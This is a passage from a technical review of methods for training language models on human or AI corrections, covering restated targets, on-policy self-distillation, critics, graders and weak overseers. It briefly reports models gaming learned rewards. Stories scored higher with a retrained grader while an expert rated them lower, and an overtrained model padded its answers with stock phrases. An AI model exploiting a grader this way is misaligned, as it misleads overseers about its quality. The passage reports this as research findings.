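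The restatements were only slightly more probable than the texts they replaced. On the problems Qwen needed help with, restating raised the average log-probability from −281 to −259 nats. On the problems it could solve alone, Qwen's own solutions averaged −83 nats, compared with −184 for the expert solutions. By these figures, 92 per cent of the total increase in log-probability came from these problems. For Llama, the share was 74 per cent.

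There are several possible reasons. The restatements may be longer than the originals, which lowers their total probability. Some may copy the expert's phrasing, because the check covered only the answer. Or the remaining surprise may come from the mathematics, in which case no restatement could remove it without losing what the expert was teaching.

### Training a model to restate

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, point out a flaw in using a fixed prompt. The model writes the restatement with the expert's solution in front of it, but later has to produce it from the question alone. A text can be probable in the first setting and improbable in the second. They therefore trained a rewriter, a small set of parameters added to the model, with GRPO and this reward:

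reward = check × (1 + a × naturalness + b × variety)

The check is 1 if a program accepts the final answer and another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, accepts the reasoning. Otherwise it is 0. Naturalness grows with the text's average log-probability per token given only the question. Variety measures how much a restatement differs in meaning from others for the same problem. The weights a and b set the balance. As before, the researchers used the original solution if a restatement failed the check.

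The researchers then ran SFT on 50,000 problems and measured accuracy in mathematics and on general benchmarks that exclude mathematics. SDFT, an earlier method, restates every solution with a fixed prompt. For the GRPO row, the researchers trained the model itself by reinforcement learning.

| Training | Llama 1B, maths | Llama 1B, general | Llama 3B, maths | Llama 3B, general | Mistral 7B, maths | Mistral 7B, general |
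|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 27.3 | 18.9 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| SFT, original solutions | 15.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 37.3 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| SDFT | 13.8 | 23.8 | 19.8 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 35.4 |
| *Mind the Gap* method | 12.9 | 24.4 | 20.3 | 40.4 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| GRPO | 12.9 | 25.9 | 19.8 | 43.2 | 13.6 | 36.3 |
| SFT, trained rewriter | 15.1 | 25.9 | 21.1 | 43.2 | 16.5 | 37.6 |

The trained rewriter kept most or all of the improvement in mathematics and prevented 60 to 75 per cent of the general losses for the Llama models and Mistral. GRPO also caused less forgetting than SFT, but the models learned less from it. Restating with a fixed prompt reduced forgetting a little, but in every case the models learned less mathematics than they did from SFT on the originals.

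That last result conflicts with Zhao and colleagues, who found that models learned more mathematics from restated solutions than from the originals. The experiments used different models and training settings. In the earlier one, plain SFT barely helped Qwen and harmed Llama, so restating had more damage to prevent. Where SFT on the originals already works, restating may protect other abilities without improving how well the model learns the new one.

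Naturalness seems to be what mattered for forgetting. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the reward, the general score of the 3-billion-parameter Llama fell from 43.2 to 39.4, slightly below the scores of the fixed-prompt methods. Training the rewriter took about 38 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for the SFT run, but the rewriter can be reused. One trained on mathematics also worked on medical exam questions. SFT on its restatements raised accuracy from 50.2 to 63.9 per cent and lowered the general score by 2 points. SFT on the original answers raised accuracy to 64.8 per cent but lowered the general score by almost 10 points.

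### Checking that the content survived

In all the mathematical experiments, a program can compare the final answer with a known one, but even there the check can miss flawed reasoning. Mistral's own answers to common-sense questions led to the worst result in Ren and colleagues' table. When the researchers read those answers, they found many that reached the right option through poor reasoning, which is the same failure as the translation system's apostrophe.

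A check on the conclusion would be useless for the pasta question, because the conclusion in the model's mistaken answer, that pasta takes longer to cook at altitude, was already correct. A restatement that still gave the cold as the reason would pass. Rewarding the rewriter for naturalness would favour that restatement, because the model is more likely to produce the old explanation than the new one. Such a reward works against any part of a correction that the check doesn't cover.

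A restated judgement is harder to check than a restated fact. Suppose an overseer rewrites the assessment of a business plan to say that the main risk is timing, not cost. A restatement might mention both risks and contain no false statement, but omit that timing is the main one. Chen and colleagues faced this difficulty when they had a model choose which of five restated summaries best followed the feedback. Human judges preferred its choice to a random one 56 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the longest summary.

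Models have improved a lot since then, and comparing a restatement with a correction is easier than judging the original answer. The overseer could also make the comparison, since it knows what it meant. But there is little evidence on how reliable such checks are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare DeepSeek-V3.2's judgments of reasoning with human judgments.

A restatement can also pass a check for preserved content when that content doesn't belong in the answer. For example, a model can accurately restate "Your water boils at about 92 °C" even though the question never mentioned the altitude. The restatement may do more harm than the original, since familiar wording is easier to learn. A developer has to remove unsupported corrections before restating the rest.

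### The cases that restating leaves out

When no restatement passes, most of these methods use the expert's original text. In the *Mind the Gap* data, this happened for 16 per cent of problems with Qwen and 10 per cent with Llama. Wang and colleagues' rewriter failed the check for 40 per cent of problems with the smallest model and about 25 per cent with the others.

The expert solutions that Qwen couldn't restate had an average log-probability of −296 nats, the lowest of the three groups. They make up 16 per cent of the rewritten dataset but account for 29 per cent of its total surprise, and so of the initial SFT loss. The procedure therefore keeps the overseer's wording for the corrections that are furthest from what the model would write.

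Chen and colleagues left these cases out, which avoids training the model on wording unlike its own but also loses what the corrections could teach it. Wang and colleagues chose to keep them to avoid losing supervision. A developer could instead ask the overseer to make the smallest edit that corrects the model's answer. The edited answer wouldn't need restating, but a solution with the wrong plan may have no small edit that fixes it.

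### Can the model revise as asked?

Restating a correction assumes that the model can change a text as instructed. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with requirements that a program can check completely, such as writing an exact number of words, placing a given word in a given position or avoiding certain words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. The researchers did not train the models.

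Average success across three kinds of requirement ranged from 17.4 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0 per cent. The 12 models the researchers ran locally averaged 39.3 per cent, but models of similar size differed widely, with Llama 3.1 8B at 75.8 per cent and Qwen3 8B at 38.1. When Llama and three other models started from the same drafts, Llama still led by at least 42 points on exact-length tasks, so it was better at revising as well as at writing first drafts.

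Asking again does not reliably fix the problem. When models failed, they often returned to a draft they had already tried. Removing the earlier conversation changed how often they escaped this loop but did not reliably raise their final success rate. Jiang and colleagues also cite *Feedback Friction* (2025), which found that models can stick to wrong answers even after receiving targeted critiques written with access to the correct answers.

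This weakness matters for the experiments on restating, which mostly used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues suspect it explains why Qwen restated only 60 per cent of the solutions it needed help with, while Llama, which is better at following instructions, restated 78 per cent. Today's strongest models have almost no trouble with such requirements. But carrying over an argument is a different task from counting words, and there may be no program that can list which parts of the argument are still missing.

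## Using the correction as context instead of as a target

Restating a correction still requires a new text for the model to imitate, but on-policy self-distillation does not. The developer trains the model on its own original answer and uses the correction only to decide which tokens of that answer should become more or less probable. The model reads the overseer's words during training but doesn't have to produce them.

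### Rescoring an answer with the correction in view

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the question without help.
2. The overseer writes a correction, or a critique explaining what is wrong with the answer.
3. The developer adds this text to the prompt and has the same model rescore the original answer. With the extra text in its prompt, the model acts as the self-teacher.
4. Training moves the model's unaided predictions towards the self-teacher's.

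Rescoring is cheap. As Lee, Han and colleagues explain in *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026), the answer already exists, so the self-teacher can score all its tokens in a single pass through the network. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, give the training signal at each token as

signal = ln p(token | question, correction, earlier tokens) − ln p(token | question, earlier tokens)

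Suppose the self-teacher reads the full rewrite of the pasta answer and then rescores five words of the original, "the air there is colder". The probabilities are again invented.

| Token | Probability without the correction | Probability with it | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| air | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| there | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| colder | 0.50 | 0.01 | −3.91 |

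The signal is strongest at the error. It is also negative at "there", because the rewrite makes other continuations of "the air", such as "pressure", more likely.

A method that used only these five values would lower the probability of "colder" without specifying which word should replace it, which can also happen with DPO. Kara and Ersoy therefore compare the two predictions over the whole vocabulary. If the rewrite raises the probability of "thinner" at the position of "colder" from 0.02 to 0.70, training can make "thinner" more likely there even though the model didn't sample it.

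The signal's average over the tokens that the model would sample at a position is −KL(model‖self-teacher), so raising it brings the model closer to the self-teacher. Kara and Ersoy used the other direction, KL(self-teacher‖model), which has the same minimum. Their self-teacher is the reference model (the frozen original) with a correction in its prompt. Training therefore works like an ordinary KL penalty, except that it measures distance from the original model's predictions given the correction. It holds the model to its old behaviour wherever the correction doesn't change those predictions.

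### Why the overseer's words can be improbable

If the model's probabilities were fully consistent with one another, Bayes' rule would give the total signal for an answer as

ln p(correction | question, answer) − ln p(correction | question)

The second term is the same for every answer to the question, so it cancels when training compares them. The comparison depends on whether the correction is more probable alongside one answer than alongside another, and it doesn't matter that the correction is improbable.

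Suppose the model cites pressure in 10 per cent of its answers and cold in the rest. Suppose also that the full rewrite has a log-probability of −77.9 nats given only the question, −75.6 after an answer that cites pressure, and −81.6 after one that cites cold. The 6-nat difference between the last two multiplies the odds of citing pressure by about 400, from 1:9 to about 45:1.

If the model follows Bayes' rule, the self-teacher is the optimum of penalised training with β = 1 and a reward of ln p(correction | question, answer). Real models follow the rule only loosely, so this explains the method but is not a guarantee. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) mentions a method that similarly analyses the signal as pointwise mutual information.

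The model's predictions therefore need to change in the right places when it reads the correction. A model that would never write "presses less on the water" can still use that phrase to lower the probability of "colder".

### Critiques that follow the model's own steps

Kara and Ersoy tested what kind of text the self-teacher should read. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 282 mathematics problems that it had solved in fewer than five of 16 attempts. They trained one version with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. A second version used a self-teacher that read a reference solution. In the third, the self-teacher read a step-aligned critique by QwQ-32B, a larger model that had seen both the small model's answer and the reference solution.

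The critique repeated the correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step, and continued to the right answer in the small model's notation. It was close to a minimal edit, but it was used as context instead of as half of a training pair.

On 30 test problems with 12 attempts at each, average accuracy was 35.83 per cent with step-aligned critiques, 30.56 per cent with the reference solution and 19.72 per cent with reward alone. The most common of the 12 answers was right on 17, 13 and 8 problems respectively.

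The researchers chose the best checkpoint for each method by its score on these same 30 problems, which inflates all three results. The scores for the two kinds of context differ by 19 answers, so a few problems could account for the difference. The lead over GRPO is larger, but the self-teachers also ran in the model's "thinking" mode while the model in training did not. Some of that lead may come from the mode rather than the feedback.

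Plots of the signal for individual answers suggest why the reference solution helped less. One problem asks for all functions satisfying a certain equation. The small model began by trying constant functions, while the reference solution began by setting two variables equal. Both concluded that the function is always 1. But the signal from the reference solution was negative at almost every token of the small model's correct answer, because the self-teacher had a different derivation in its context and assigned higher probability to that derivation's notation and order. Training on this signal would discourage correct steps for being phrased differently from the reference.

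The critique of the same answer reproduced the small model's solution, and the signal was positive throughout. Kara and Ersoy found that the amount of copying matters:

- When the critique only stated that a step was correct, without repeating it, the signal on that step was again mostly negative.
- When the critique repeated the whole answer, including the error, and added a correction afterwards, the signal was positive almost everywhere, even on the error.
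- When the critique repeated the correct steps and replaced the wrong one, the signal was positive before the error and sharply negative after it.

The researchers suggest that induction heads are responsible. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. When the correct steps or an error are copied into the prompt, the self-teacher assigns the copied text a higher probability. This hypothesis fits the plots, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

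The method also has less usable material when an answer is bad from the start. In one example, the small model guessed values until it ran out of space. The critic could keep little of that answer and wrote a complete solution of its own, so the resulting signal resembled the one from a reference solution.

### Does the signal appear at the errors?

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, measured this over many answers instead of reading individual plots. They collected three models' wrong answers to mathematics problems and to Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, which are about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A language model marked the sentences containing errors, and the researchers kept those that both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed were wrong. For two of the three models, Claude Sonnet 5 had also done the marking,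 so only GPT-5.2's check was independent.

They used two signals. The first is how much the context shifts the self-teacher's whole prediction, measured as a KL divergence. The second is how much the context changes the log-probability of the model's own token, as in the pasta table. They subtracted from each signal the value obtained with an irrelevant context, such as a reference solution to a different problem.

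They then compared the 20 tokens after the first error with similar stretches after correct sentences earlier in the same answer:

Z = (mean signal after the error − average signal after correct sentences) / (standard deviation across the correct sentences)

Finally, they subtracted the Z they got by treating a random correct sentence as the error. A useful context should give a positive Z for the shift, because predictions change most at the error, and a negative Z for the token, because the text the model wrote there becomes less probable. Each pair in the table gives the Z for the shift first, then the Z for the token.

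| Model and context | Logic puzzles | Easier mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, reference solution | −0.17, +0.11 | +0.14, −0.14 | +0.07, +0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75, −0.62 | +0.99, −0.90 | +0.78, −0.54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, its own critique | +0.16, −0.07 | +0.25, −0.14 | +0.18, −0.07 |
| Olmo-3-32B, reference solution | +0.09, −0.41 | +0.21, −0.09 | +0.15, −0.06 |
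| Olmo-3-32B, critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.76, −0.43 | +0.96, −0.50 | +1.20, −0.62 |
| Olmo-3-32B, its own critique | +0.47, −0.01 | +0.54, −0.39 | +0.40, −0.42 |

The reference solution had almost no specific effect at the errors. The main exception was Olmo on the logic puzzles, where the solution lowered the probability of the wrong tokens about as much as GPT-5.2's critique did. GPT-5.2's critiques had clear effects in every column, even though GPT-5.2 had seen the same reference solution as the self-teacher.

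The models' own critiques were weaker. Qwen's critiques shifted its predictions in roughly the right places, but their effect on the wrong tokens was too small to distinguish from zero. Individual answers also varied a lot around the averages. With Qwen as self-teacher and GPT-5.2 as critic, the signal on the model's tokens moved in the right direction for only 46 to 56 per cent of answers.

Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error requires searching for it. A model that writes a critique can compare the answer with the solution and look for where they diverge, but a model that only rescores the answer never makes that comparison. Qwen makes the comparison poorly even when it writes a critique. Given the reference solution, it quoted text within five sentences of a marked error in only about a fifth of wrong answers, compared with around 60 per cent for GPT-5.2.

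Each critique quoted short passages from the answer and gave a reason after each one. On the logic puzzles, quotations without reasons still located the error (a shift of +0.71) but had little effect on the wrong tokens (−0.16). The corresponding figures for reasons without quotations were +0.48 and −0.47. The quotation mainly helps the self-teacher locate the error, and the reason helps it make the right change. For the pasta answer, a critique with both would be "'the air there is colder': the cause is lower pressure, not cold."

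### How far the two experiments agree

Kara and Ersoy found a widespread negative signal from reference solutions, whereas Maniparambil and colleagues found almost none at the errors. These results are compatible because Z measures how much the error stands out from the rest of the answer. For example, a signal of −0.3 at every token would penalise the whole answer and still give a Z of zero. In both experiments, the reference solution did not distinguish wrong steps from right ones. Maniparambil and colleagues also found that the average signal from a reference solution did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same problem.

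Both also found that quoting an error can keep its probability from falling. When a larger model, Qwen3-8B, rescored the logic puzzles after reading quotations without reasons, the wrong tokens tended to become slightly more probable. In a check on errors that people had marked, critiques lowered the probability of one model's wrong tokens only when the researchers excluded the tokens the critiques quoted.

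Training on reference solutions worked anyway, which is harder to explain. In Kara and Ersoy's experiment it beat reward alone by nearly 11 points. Maniparambil and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on larger ones. GRPO reached 50.9 per cent. Adding a self-teacher with reference solutions raised this by 5.8 points, and adding critiques instead raised it by 5.5. With both, the model reached 60.6 per cent, or 59.3 when it wrote the critiques itself.

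A signal that doesn't single out errors can therefore still be useful, perhaps because it teaches a better general approach. The experiments support adding critiques to reference solutions more strongly than replacing reference solutions with critiques. They also don't isolate the effect of foreign wording, since critiques and reference solutions differ in content and structure as well as style. A direct test would give the self-teacher the same critique twice, once in the overseer's words and once in the model's.

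### Learning from the second attempt

The self-teacher can also write a new answer instead of rescoring the old one. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer a question, read a critique by a much larger model and answer again. They then trained the model to give the second answer without seeing the critique. The second answer resembles a restated correction, but a reward determines how strongly training promotes it.

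Suppose that one of eight first answers is right, and that all eight second answers are right. GRPO would subtract the average reward of the second answers from each one's reward, which leaves zero and so no training signal. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first answers. This leaves 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 for each second answer, so there is still a training signal when every critique leads to a right answer.

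Song and colleagues' other main choice was to leave out a factor needed to pursue the ordinary reward objective exactly. With that factor, training would multiply each second answer's contribution by its probability without the critique, divided by its probability with the critique. If its log-probability is −40 nats without the critique and −15 with it, the factor is e⁻²⁵, or about one in 72 billion, so improbable texts would again count for almost nothing. Leaving the factor out biases the update but makes it behave more like SFT. Versions that kept a limited form of the factor were unstable and did worse.

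They also tested feedback modelling, which adds a loss for predicting the critique from the question and the answer. This trains the model on the overseer's wording, but only in reply to a prompt that asks for a critique, so the model doesn't have to use that wording in its answers. The table gives scores for first answers without any critique. All are percentages except the story ratings, which run from 1 to 10.

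| Task | No training | GRPO | GRPO over two attempts | Second answers as targets | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary matrix puzzles | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Story writing | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

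GRPO over two attempts let the model read a critique of its first answer before giving a second, and rewarded both answers. The model's first answers were no better than with ordinary GRPO, except on the matrix puzzles. Seeing corrections during training isn't enough, because the model can learn to rely on them. Training has to teach the model to answer the prompt alone as it would after reading a correction.

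Both new methods greatly improved first answers on puzzles, where the test problems resemble the training problems, but beat GRPO by only a few points in mathematics. Using second answers as targets worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, so the content of the critiques contributed to the gains.

### Separating the feedback from the self-teacher's habits

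A self-teacher can differ from the model in training for reasons unrelated to the correction. Its weights may be older, or a longer prompt may change its style. Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, remove such differences by running the teacher twice, with and without the feedback, and using only the change. For a token whose probability goes from p to q, they define the score

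S = (q − p)/(1 − p) if the probability rises, and (q − p)/p if it falls

A token's score is the change in its probability divided by the largest change possible in that direction. In the pasta example, the probability of "colder" falls from 0.50 to 0.01, which scores −0.98, and the probability of "thinner" rises from 0.02 to 0.70, which scores +0.69.

A difference in log-probabilities can overvalue small changes to unlikely tokens. Suppose feedback raises the probability of the right token from 95 to 98 per cent and that of a wrong one from 1 to 1.2 per cent. The log difference is 0.03 for the right token and 0.18 for the wrong one. Dividing each increase in probability by the largest increase possible gives scores of 0.60 and 0.002 instead. In a synthetic test, repeated training on the log differences could make a model prefer the wrong token.

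The target for training is then

target probability = model's current probability × exp(b × S) / Z

where b sets the strength and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the optimum of penalised reward training again, with S as the reward and b in place of 1/β. Because S lies between −1 and 1, one target can change a token's probability by a factor of at most e²ᵇ. That limit isn't permanent, since each new target starts from the model's latest predictions, much as when a developer keeps moving the reference model.

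The most relevant test for corrections used 20 invented facts about where objects were. Qwen3.5-2B answered multiple-choice questions with ten options, and a judge with the answer key wrote feedback. Neither the model nor its teacher knew the facts, and the model gave some of the right answers almost no probability. Without feedback in the prompt, accuracy on the same questions rose from 2.8 per cent before training to 98.3 per cent afterwards. Standard self-distillation reached 61.0 per cent, and a method based on log differences reached 41.7 per cent.

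The model therefore learned content it had almost never produced, without ever having to repeat the feedback. The test measures whether the model recalls facts it trained on, not whether it can use them elsewhere. The new score also isn't the only cause of the improvement, because Moeini and colleagues trained partly on answers that the teacher wrote with the feedback in its context. On new science questions, the full method beat standard self-distillation by 14.3 points in chemistry and 12.0 in physics, but by less than a point in biology and materials science.

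### Predicting the gain before training

A developer can check in advance whether a model is able to use a correction, by putting it in the prompt and seeing whether the answers improve. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, compared this starting advantage with the gain from training. They used Qwen3-8B on programming problems, with six kinds of context that included test feedback, general advice, correct solutions and no extra information. The best-fitting line was

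gain in accuracy = 1.49 × (self-teacher's accuracy − model's accuracy, before training) − 0.003

The line explained 94.9 per cent of the variation among the six. It predicts that a context that raises accuracy by 10 points in the prompt would give a gain of about 14.6 points from training. Its intercept is close to zero, so it predicts no gain from a context that doesn't help in the prompt. The gain can exceed the starting advantage because the self-teacher's weights followed those of the model in training, so the self-teacher improved too. He and colleagues also measured the two quantities at different sampling temperatures.

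The relationship held across four sizes of Qwen, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with nearly the same slope. The researchers left out inconclusive runs with a 14-billion-parameter model. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct the slope was only 0.66, apparently based on three contexts, so a developer would have to refit the line for each model family. The researchers also report exactly the same fit when they predict each context from the others. That fit should normally be worse, so the law's accuracy on a new context is less certain than it looks.

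A large starting advantage shows that the model can use the information, but doesn't show that the model should learn it. In one of Kara and Ersoy's examples, the question is how many solutions 2x + 3y = 763 has. The small model considered all integers, including negative ones, and correctly answered that there are infinitely many. The reference solution allowed only non-negative integers and gave 127. The critic marked the model's step as wrong for ignoring a condition that wasn't in the question. A self-teacher that read the critique could easily reach 127, but, as with "92 °C", nothing in the question supports that answer.

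### When the model can't or won't use the correction

If the model doesn't understand a correction, or keeps its answer after reading it, its predictions barely change. Suppose the full rewrite lowers the probability of "colder" only from 0.50 to 0.45. The signal there is −0.11, so training barely changes the model. With Moeini and colleagues' method, a correction that doesn't change the model's predictions gives a target identical to them. SFT, by contrast, can raise the probability of a text that the model doesn't understand.

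A misunderstood correction can also change the wrong predictions. The same rewrite mentions spaghetti, so having it in context might lower the model's probability for "pasta" from 0.50 to 0.05, a signal of −2.30. Training would then push about 20 times as hard against this harmless word as against the error. The model would adopt the overseer's wording and keep its own mistake, even though it never trained on the overseer's text. A developer who looked only at the size of the signal would think the correction was working.

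Sometimes a model that could use the correction fails to because the answer it is given already contains the mistake. Moeini and colleagues found that once an answer had committed to a wrong option, the teacher tended to continue from that option despite the feedback, so only the few tokens before the choice carried information from the correction. This is one reason they added answers that the teacher wrote from the beginning. The starting advantage can also be misleading, because it measures how well a self-teacher writes a fresh answer, whereas rescoring requires it to react to an answer that has already gone wrong.

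None of these methods can help as much on difficult problems. Maniparambil and colleagues had Olmo-3-32B-Think resume its own wrong answers at the first sentence that its critique had flagged, with the critique included in the context. On 19 problems that it had failed eight times each, only 9.3 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with 4.3 per cent when it resumed at a fixed point with just a cue to reconsider. Lee and colleagues warn that training towards a self-teacher whose revisions are wrong can make performance collapse. They limit the size of each update, which makes training more stable but can't supply understanding that the self-teacher lacks.

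Before training, a developer can therefore test whether the model answers correctly with each correction in the prompt, and whether rescoring lowers the probability of the error more than that of the sound parts. If a correction fails the first test, the overseer can explain the missing step. If it fails only the second, a critique that points to the error may be enough. A stronger model can also do the rescoring. When Qwen3-8B replaced Qwen3-1.7B for rescoring on the logic puzzles, the shift at the errors after GPT-5.2's critiques rose from 0.75 to 1.20, and the effect on the wrong tokens strengthened from −0.62 to −0.79.

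## Where corrections should enter a system for supervising models at scale

A developer can use a correction as an SFT target, the preferred response in a preference pair, training data for a reward model or a critic (a model that writes critiques), the source of a restatement, or context for a self-teacher. These uses differ in how much the overseer has to write, how much of that text the model has to reproduce, and where the point of the correction can get lost.

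### One correction, five routes

Suppose the correction is the full rewrite of the pasta answer, with its spaghetti and its air that "presses less on the water".

| Route | How much of the overseer's text the model learns to write | What the overseer must supply | Where the point about pressure can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT target | All of it, word by word | A complete answer that is good throughout | The words about physics get a small share of the training |
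| Preference pair | Whatever sets it apart from the original | An answer better than the original | The original becomes rarer, and a third answer takes its place |
| Data for a reward model or critic | None directly, because the text trains a second model | A corrected answer, a ranking or a critique | The second model misses the point, or the main model never samples an answer that mentions pressure |
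| Restated target | Only phrases that survive the restatement | A correction in any form, and perhaps a check | The restatement softens or drops the point |
| Context for a self-teacher | None directly, because only the self-teacher reads it | A correction or a one-sentence critique | The self-teacher's predictions don't change, or change at the wrong words |

Only the first two routes train the model on the rewrite itself, so they need the best writing from the overseer. In the other three, the sentence "The cause is lower pressure, not cold" could work as well as the rewrite.

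A developer can also combine routes, as Misra and colleagues did by training on the same edits as both SFT targets and preference pairs. Researchers have usually compared only two or three routes, using models and tasks that differ between studies, so any ranking of all five is partly conjecture.

### What developers have done

The best-known early system, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), had an assistant model write its own corrections. The assistant answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised its answer against one of 16 written principles and revised it, four times per prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions for about 183,000 prompts. People wrote the principles and a few worked examples, and the assistant wrote the answers, criticisms and revisions.

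The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. The assistant could probably already write a less harmful answer and only needed to be prompted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn from its own revisions, but only weak evidence that it can learn anything new from them.

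A second stage used reinforcement learning based on AI judgements of which answer was less harmful. Bai and colleagues describe the revisions as a way to reduce the exploration this stage needed, which addresses the sampling problem. Models trained too long in this stage began adding stock phrases to their answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Keeping the overseer's text out of the training targets doesn't guarantee natural wording, because a model can also learn set phrases from a reward.

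Meta's Llama models show why developers began asking people to do more than choose between answers. *Llama 2* (2023) reports on more than a million comparisons collected in 14 batches. As the models improved, annotators increasingly rated the better answer "negligibly better" or were unsure. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators could then edit the answer they had chosen, or give the model feedback and have it refine the answer. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

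Meta trained its reward model on these rankings. Most of the SFT data came from the chat model's own samples. For each prompt, the chat model wrote 10 to 30 answers and the reward model picked the best. An annotator's edit could therefore influence the chat model without being used as a training target. But the reward model can pick only from what the chat model writes. If the chat model cites pressure in one answer out of ten, a set of 30 samples has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such answer, but if it does so in one out of 1,000, the chance falls to 3 per cent.

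Meta ran DPO with β set to 0.1 and added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop the preferred answers from becoming less likely. It also discarded examples whose answers were too similar. This filter could remove minimal edits too, depending on how similarity is measured.

In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA built separate models for giving feedback and for acting on it. The team recruited more than 7,000 people to write feedback on answers, and other annotators to edit the answers accordingly. The team left out answers that most annotators had rated "not helpful", because these needed complete rewrites. The 14,461 answers with edits therefore cover only faults that an edit can fix. In the early stages, even the human editors often changed what they personally thought needed changing instead of following the feedback.

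After SFT on these edits, the editing model returned about 30 per cent of answers unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to copy because human edits keep most of the original, so copying keeps the loss low on most tokens. Yakovleva and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained on whole edited texts instead of the changed words. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that ranked good edits above bad edits and plain copies, which stopped the copying.

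The team then trained models to produce the edited answers from the prompt alone. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.3 to 55.5. Much of that gain is ordinary distillation, since 70-billion-parameter models had written the answers. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which had written the first drafts, rose from 85.0 to 88.4. The smaller model's answers on another benchmark grew from 1,320 to 3,380 characters on average, so it learned the form of the edited answers as well as whatever made them better.

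### Teaching a critic or a grader instead

OpenAI used people's descriptions of errors to train a critic. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. Contractors then ranked critiques of the faulty code, and the researchers used RLHF to train a critic on those rankings. Contractors could recognise a good critique more easily when they knew where the bug was.

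On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". In 24 per cent of the cases where the critic reported a problem and a person checked it, the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second person gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. However, the critic alone invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people working with it, who did so more often than people working alone.

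McAleese and colleagues did not train an assistant on the improved reviews. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better assistant, but noted that this could fail if the critic introduces consistent biases, which training would then reinforce.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) traced the effect of an overseer's written feedback through to the final model. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with a copy of the same model as the grader. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert and wrote a detailed assessment and a score for some of the stories. Every few hundred steps, they retrained the grader on assessments of the latest stories.

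An untrained grader achieved 8 per cent of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores. A grader trained to reproduce the expert's full assessments achieved about 80 per cent of that improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert samples, and all of it with three times fewer.

In another version, the grader read the expert's feedback and wrote its own assessment, and the researchers trained it on that assessment. With the same amount of data, this also achieved about 80 per cent, even when the grader saw the feedback without the score. A grader trained on scores alone did much worse, although it had far more data. Within 200 steps of each update, the stories were getting better scores from the grader and worse ones from the expert.

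The grader therefore needed the expert's reasons but not the expert's phrasing. This is the most direct support for sending corrections to a reward model and for restating them first. The evidence comes from one or two runs per method, and the expert was a language model much stronger than the writer.

Self-teachers were also common enough that *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) treats them as a family of methods. Their extra context can include worked solutions, feedback on a particular attempt, or reusable instructions. Like Ye and Benton's work, the experiments on self-teachers are research and not accounts of how a company trains its products.

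### When the overseer is less able than the model

An overseer less able than the model may notice one fault in an answer that it could not have written itself. If the overseer then rewrites the whole answer, it replaces the model's good work along with the mistake.

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, and the overseer objects to one of them. Let q be the probability that the objection is right. If it is right, the correction replaces a false claim with a true one, and if it is wrong, it does the reverse. Suppose also that the model is wrong about each of the other 19 claims 2 per cent of the time, and that the overseer would be wrong about each 10 per cent of the time. The expected number of errors is

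original answer: 0.38 + q

minimal edit: 0.38 + (1 − q)

full rewrite: 1.90 + (1 − q)

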